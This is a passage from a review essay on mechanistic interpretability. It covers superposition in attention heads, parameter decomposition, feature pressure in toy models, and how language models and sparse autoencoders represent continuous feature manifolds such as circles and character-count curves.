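| [2] | no | raises [5] | lowers [5] | no preference |

Together, the heads carry out an if-then test. The same method works without error for many skip-trigrams, so the network doesn't have to fit many items into too few places and tolerate the interference. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they were no longer certain this should be called superposition, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space. Trained networks were also less tidy than the table, with each head handling some of the skip-trigrams.

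A reader commenting on Greenspan and Wynroe's *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* called the episode a cautionary tale. The reader argued that a one-layer attention model isn't really a collection of skip-trigrams, and that the network had learned a sensible division of labour the researchers hadn't thought of. This criticism of the example seems right to me, but it doesn't bear on the general hypothesis.

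Greenspan and Wynroe built a different toy problem, in which the current token is always the same and the answer depends on which two of four signal tokens came before it. Their two heads learned opposite orders of preference. One attends to 2 if it is present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1, while the other prefers 1, then 4, then 3, then 2. Given a 3 and a 4, the first head attends to 3, so there is no 2, and it raises the answers for 3 paired with 1, 3 or 4. The second attends to 4, so there is no 1, and it raises the answers for 4 paired with 2, 3 or 4. Both heads raise only the correct answer, the one for 3 and 4 together. The computation really does span two heads, though it didn't need to, because a single head with at least four dimensions could also solve the problem.

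A third toy model came closer to the kind of superposition described in 2022. In January 2024 Anthropic took five artificial attention patterns, each with its own OV circuit, and trained a network to mix them into two heads. The five formed a geometry much like that of features in superposition, as long as the OV circuits were sparse. But the network was given the attention patterns, while a real head has to compute its own from queries and keys.

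### Tests on an 18-layer model

In *Progress on Attention* (April 2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported training a "multitoken transcoder" with 100,000 features to imitate an attention layer in an 18-layer transformer language model. Each feature moves information between positions using its own learned mixture of the layer's attention patterns. One feature attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s.

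For comparison, the team trained a version that tied each feature to one head. At equal reconstruction error, it usually needed two to four times as many active features (L0), and its features attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. The team said this moderately increased their confidence in attention superposition. Features that can mix heads are bound to fit at least as well as features that can't, so the evidence is the size of the gap and the loss of interpretability.

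Jermyn and colleagues also found signs of features that span layers. They trained SAEs on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which hold the information that the heads in those layers can pass on. One SAE for both layers needed about half the L0 of two separate ones. But both layers read from the same running sum of activations, so part of that reduction could come from picking up the same information twice.

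These results support the claim that attention features often span several heads, but they don't establish superposition in the narrower sense. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for layers that perform more computations than there are heads sharing them. A computation can span several heads even when there are no more computations than heads.

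### Why does a head attend where it does?

The multitoken transcoder uses the original model's attention patterns, so it can show what information moves and where, but not why. Jermyn and colleagues considered this the biggest remaining question. For example, when a model answers a multiple-choice question, the interesting part is how a head comes to attend to the right option.

To answer this question, they tried to rebuild attention patterns from matched pairs of query and key features. The simplest version of this method couldn't rebuild the patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and all of them were for induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copying what came next. Adding more features barely improved the result.

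Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use features from an existing dictionary instead. If the current position contains features $d_m$ with strengths $a_m$, and an earlier position contains features $d_n$ with strengths $b_n$, the attention score splits into one term for each pair:

$$\sum_{m,n} a_m b_n\; d_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_n$$

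*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) applied this kind of breakdown to heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a poem, one head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The strongest pair of features is an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head is matching rhymes.

Other heads were harder to explain. One early head does three unrelated things: it links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, links the pieces of long words, and connects line breaks to measure line width. This explanation is incomplete, because the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, and the analysis did not predict the cut-off. Another head finds the odd one out. Given 185 sentences that wrongly listed a foreign city among a country's cities, it attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. But many of its ordinary examples don't clearly fit that description,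 and Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what it does.

Several groups outside Anthropic study this question through the attention head's own matrices. Franco and Crovella's *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025) identifies low-dimensional features that one part of a model writes and a later head reads to determine where to attend. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) breaks attention into contributions from a matrix's singular vectors, its natural input and output directions. In a toy model, a few of these contributions account for the attention only if a relevant pair of features is present. In Pythia, a family of open language models, the breakdown becomes sparser during training. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small subspaces where queries and keys match,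 for instance on a word's category, and measures how much of an attention score they leave unexplained, which helps avoid mistaking a plausible pair of features for a full explanation.

### Taking the parameters apart

If computations span heads and layers, those may be the wrong units to start from. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting the network's parameters into components. The components must add up to the original parameters, each should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be necessary for any one input. On the 2022 toy model, the method recovered one component for each feature in superposition.

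Bushnaq and colleagues scaled the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

where $V_c$ is the direction a piece reads from and $U_c$ the direction it writes to. This is the form of the May map again, except that the algorithm has to find the directions without a dictionary of features. To stop it from inventing a separate piece for every training example, the researchers require the output to survive the removal of any combination of pieces marked as unnecessary, including combinations chosen to do the most damage.

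The model needed an average of 205 pieces at each token position. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 were still in regular use. Larger transcoder dictionaries, by contrast, kept filling with split features.

In the attention layers, most pieces had weight in several heads. One head mostly attends one token back, so researchers would normally label it a "previous token head". Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to a query piece and a key piece that span several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended there strongly. This is stronger evidence than the transcoder comparison, because it comes from intervening on the model's own weights. A detector for phrases such as "it is" is less spread out, sitting mainly in one head with a smaller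 part in a second.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) ties such pieces to features in activation space and tests them on heads whose roles earlier work had described. These heads help a model end a sentence about John and Mary, in which John appears twice, with "Mary". One of the heads detects repeated names, and removing a piece of it that responds mainly to "John" greatly weakened the attention from the second "John" to the first.

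The decompositions still reproduce the model imperfectly. With only the pieces marked as necessary, the 67-million-parameter model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original had reached after 8–12% of its training. A determined search could also find pieces marked as unnecessary whose removal severely degraded the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want decompositions to withstand such a search completely, because it can exploit random interference in otherwise idle circuits.

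Interference therefore remains a problem for this approach too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, treats how to separate interference from intended connections as an open question for parameter decomposition. Turner and colleagues expect multiplying consecutive pieces together to produce unwanted virtual weights, much like the one from "IN" to "utions".

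## Are features separate units or points on a continuous shape?

Listing a network's features, or drawing connections between them, only makes sense if features are separate items. Three short notes in the May update are about how features are arranged in space, and Chris Olah and Josh Batson question whether features are separate in their note on feature manifolds.

### Feature pressure

Elhage and colleagues used fractional dimensionality to measure how much of a dimension a feature has to itself. It is 1/2 for each feature in an opposed pair and 2/5 for each feature in a pentagon. In the pentagon, a feature's squared overlap with itself is 1, and its squared overlaps with the other four directions, which lie 72 or 144 degrees away, add up to 1.5. Dividing 1 by the total of 2.5 gives 2/5. Five features at 2/5 each add up to 2, the number of dimensions a pentagon occupies.

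The 2022 experiments used 400 features and 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues thought that the number of features hardly mattered as long as it was much larger than the number of dimensions. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah later found that it matters more than that. They called the ratio of the number of features a network would ideally represent to the number of dimensions it has "feature pressure". In some settings, tidy shapes appeared only with higher feature pressure or longer training. The effect of feature pressure was strongest with very sparse inputs.

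This confused Henighan and Olah, because the network ends up leaving the extra features out. A feature whose vector is exactly zero has no effect on the hidden layer, so it shouldn't affect how the other features are arranged. They guessed that the extra features might keep tiny vectors that add noise, or that the network might somehow be using these "epsilon features" in superposition. It's also possible that the extra features matter only early in training, while their vectors are still sizeable. They didn't test any of these explanations in the note.

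Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied the same toy model with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time. In narrow networks the features split into a represented group with sizeable vectors and a group with vectors near zero, although nothing distinguished them beforehand. Widening the network moved more features into the represented group until it contained all of them. The width needed to represent every feature grows roughly as $E\log(n/E)$, where $E$ is the average number of active features and $n$ is the total.

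Guo and colleagues' theory of these results treats the tiny vectors as exactly zero, yet closely predicts the loss and the number of represented features. This is weak evidence against the idea that epsilon features are useful. But the theory also treats the overlaps between features as random noise, so it can't explain when pentagons form, and the effect of pressure on geometry remains unexplained.

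### Two circles and a false counterexample

The "two circle" note concerns *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, which trained the toy model on limited sets of examples. The model stored each example as if it were a feature when there were few, and learned the true features when there were many. In between, more data could make the model worse on new examples, an effect known as double descent.

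In networks with two hidden dimensions, the memorised examples usually spread out around a circle. Occasionally they formed two circles of different radii, which Henighan and Olah attributed to training failing to merge them. Points on the smaller circle must then be separated by a wide angle from points on the larger one. For example, if the smaller circle has 0.9 times the radius of the larger one, the network can pick out a point on the smaller circle by measuring along that point's direction only if the nearest point on the larger circle is at least 26 degrees away. Otherwise, the point on the larger circle scores higher.

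The team thought the pattern was probably a quirk of optimisation in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had already warned that two-dimensional models are much harder to train than three-dimensional ones. They had to fit each model several times and keep the best result.

A more serious puzzle was that the team couldn't work out what networks trained on about 1,000 to 10,000 examples were doing. They feared these networks might be a counterexample to the whole picture of linear features in superposition. In July 2023 Anthropic reported that optimisation had failed here too. After trying a range of learning rates, the researchers found that memorising gives the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, where the solution with general features abruptly becomes better. Above 1,000 examples the data points overlap too much for exact memorisation, so well-trained networks memorise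 clusters of similar points instead.

The original networks had learned general features when trained on about 10,000 examples or more. Poor optimisation seems to have led them to this more useful solution on datasets well below the size at which it had the lowest training loss. The team expected such optimisation failures to be much rarer in realistic models, which have far more dimensions.

### The feature manifold toy model

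Cammarata and colleagues had found about ten curve-detector neurons in a vision network, each responding to its own range of orientations. The network could instead have represented a curve's orientation with a single neuron whose activation gives the angle, or with two neurons that give its sine and cosine. Olah and Batson wanted to know why a network would divide a continuous quantity among many neurons, and whether networks always do this.

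They took the 2022 toy model and replaced its independent features with a large number of features spaced evenly around a circle. For each data point they picked a random angle $\theta$ and a random magnitude $m$. The feature at angle $\phi$ then has the value

$$x_\phi = \begin{cases} m\cos\left(\dfrac{\phi-\theta}{\ell}\right) & \text{if } |\phi-\theta| \le \dfrac{\pi\ell}{2}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

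The length scale $\ell$ sets how finely the network has to distinguish angles. At $\ell = 1$, a feature responds to angles within 90 degrees on either side. At $\ell = 0.2$, it responds only within 18 degrees, so ten features could cover the circle without overlapping.

A short calculation, which is not in the note, shows why $\ell$ should matter. At $\ell = 1$ the network has to output $m\cos(\phi-\theta)$ with the negative values set to zero, and

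$$m\cos(\phi-\theta) = (m\cos\theta)\cos\phi + (m\sin\theta)\sin\phi$$

Two hidden numbers, $m\cos\theta$ and $m\sin\theta$, are therefore enough for every feature on the circle. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and the network doesn't need to divide. At $\ell = 0.2$, however, this response is five times too wide. A negative offset would trim the edges, but a fixed offset removes a larger share of a weak signal than of a strong one, so it can't be right for every $m$. The network then needs more dimensions, or it will make errors.

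Olah and Batson varied $\ell$ and reported "emergent discretization", in which a network represents a continuous range as separate units. They saw hints of it in various other problems, and suggested that it may be "the thing we mean when we talk about features". If so, the number of features would depend on how finely a network needs to distinguish things, which might explain why nobody can find the right number. Anthropic called the results extremely preliminary, and had seen hints that the discretization at the smallest length scale was an optimisation failure, which is a serious caveat given what happened with the memorising networks.

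### Circles and curves in language models

Curve detectors are evidence that a network divides a continuous range into units, because they are the network's own neurons. Much of the later evidence comes from SAEs, which researchers build to describe everything in terms of separate directions. Finding separate SAE features for parts of a circle therefore doesn't show that the network has divided the circle, because the division could come from the SAE.

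In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange some concepts in circles. They looked for features that need more than one dimension, which excludes any that split into independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog. They grouped similar SAE directions and examined the shape each group produced. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in the right order.

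Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so having them is not enough to do the task. Engels and colleagues then edited the activation vector for the starting day or month, moving it to another position on the circle and replacing the rest of the vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector.

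Weekdays are a poor test of discretization because there are only seven of them. Their activations sit at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between. But when the researchers gave Mistral phrases like "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the activations shifted towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively. This suggests that the model can use the space between the corners, though the test covered only 14 phrases and relied on inspecting a plot.

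Counting characters is a better test, because the count takes many values. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out how long the current line is. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages traced a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. The researchers then took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long and replaced the activations in those six dimensions with the averages for other counts. The model's line-break predictions changed to match the new counts.

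Those averages were computed without a dictionary of features, so the curve isn't an artifact of one. Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between using a single number, which would need an enormous range to keep 150 values apart, and using 150 perpendicular directions, which would waste space. Squeezing the curve into six dimensions makes it ripple. This is a form of interference, in which counts fairly far apart have opposed vectors and counts even further apart have slightly similar vectors again.

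The curve is also useful for computation. One attention head rotates the curve for the current count so that it lines up, with a small offset, with a similar curve for the line width. The head then attends most strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. The model couldn't do this with a single number, because a head that multiplied the count by the line width would get a score that kept rising as the count grew.

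In a dictionary of 10 million features, ten covered the same character count. Each was active over a limited range, such as 35–55 or 45–65, and usually two were active at once. Gurnee and colleagues note that these features resemble curve detectors. They regard the ten features and the curve as two valid descriptions of one object, but consider the features needlessly complicated when a curve is enough, and call the added complexity a "complexity tax". Even so, they needed the features to find the curve. They made little progress when they first tried without the features, partly because they didn't know that the model represents line width and character count separately.

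In this part of Haiku, the model uses a continuous curve, and the dictionary divides it into ten features. The curve detectors that inspired the May note are neurons, so the network does have separate units there. But Gurnee and colleagues note that Liv Gorton has found the same kind of ripples in curve-detector features, which suggests that these features also sample a continuous curve.

Gurnee and colleagues also ran a simulation that resembles the May toy model. They placed 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere and arranged them in a ring. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side in the ring and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve, but in three dimensions they could get stuck in bad arrangements because the curve crosses itself. The simulation isn't a replication, since it doesn't minimise the same error as the toy model, but it makes an optimisation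 failure in the May result more plausible.

### SAEs that tile a shape

An SAE can lower its training loss by dividing a circle into separate features, even if the network doesn't divide it. SAE activations can't be negative, so one simple way to cover a circle is with four directions, one for each end of two axes. To represent a point halfway between two neighbouring directions, at distance 1 from the centre, the SAE has to activate both at 0.71, for a total of 1.41. If it had a direction pointing straight at that point, the total would be 1. An L1 penalty is proportional to this total, so extra directions can reduce it.

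In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on points around a circle. The larger SAEs covered the circle with shorter arcs and reached a slightly lower loss. The researchers feared that a large SAE could use most of its features to represent a few common shapes and miss rarer concepts.

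To work out when this happens, they assumed that the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a shape falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when the SAE uses $n$ features for it. The number of concepts found then grows in proportion to the SAE's size $N$ if $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, but only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ if $\beta$ is smaller. In one simulation where only the most common concept was a continuous shape, an SAE with 100 million features found just 3 million concepts.

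Michaud and colleagues could not establish whether real SAEs have this problem. They measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for points on the surface of a sphere with six to eight dimensions, and a value that small is a concern. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.5–0.7, based on how often features fire in published SAEs. But their own formula gives the slope as $-(1+\alpha)$, and the slopes they measured were between −0.57 and −0.74. That would make $\alpha$ negative, which suggests the harmless case.

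Their most reassuring result came when they varied the distance from the centre between 0.5 and 2. The SAEs stopped improving at about two features per dimension, which would be four for a circle, and did not tile the shape. They consider this case more realistic because real features vary in strength. Gurnee and colleagues add some evidence from Haiku, where dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges instead of ever finer ones, although some features did split by line width.

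In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a shape. In "capture", a small fixed group of features describes every point on the shape. In "shattering", each feature covers its own region. In "dilution", many partly redundant features overlap. They first tested SAEs with 512 features on synthetic data in 128 dimensions, built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Capture worked best when about four features were active at a time. Fewer active features led to shattering, and more led to dilution.

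The researchers then trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's activations for temperatures, ages, dates and colours formed smooth shapes. Moving an activation along one of these shapes changed the model's output gradually, which is further evidence that the model treats them as continuous. The SAEs needed far more features to reconstruct a shape than it had dimensions, so Bhalla and colleagues concluded that current SAEs dilute shapes. In most of the SAEs, some features for calendar years tracked the final digit, firing every ten years, and others tracked the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a companion post from Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the team works, gives the example of temperature. One feature fires for cold weather and another for extreme heat, and neither label shows that they belong to the same scale.

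When Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs, the individual features matched poorly, but the positions of points along a given shape matched closely. This is the best evidence so far that the boundaries between such features come from the SAE. It doesn't contradict the stable ranges Gurnee and colleagues found in Haiku, because they varied the size of one type of dictionary.

Researchers who want to find the shapes must therefore group the features that cover each one. Engels and colleagues had grouped features by the similarity of their directions, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this separated known shapes poorly. Features that cover neighbouring parts of a shape needn't point in similar directions. Grouping features by how strongly they tend to fire together or apart worked better, recovering the shapes for temperature and colour and revealing an unexpected one for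 measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call this a workaround, because a feature that responds to several unrelated things makes the groups less distinct.
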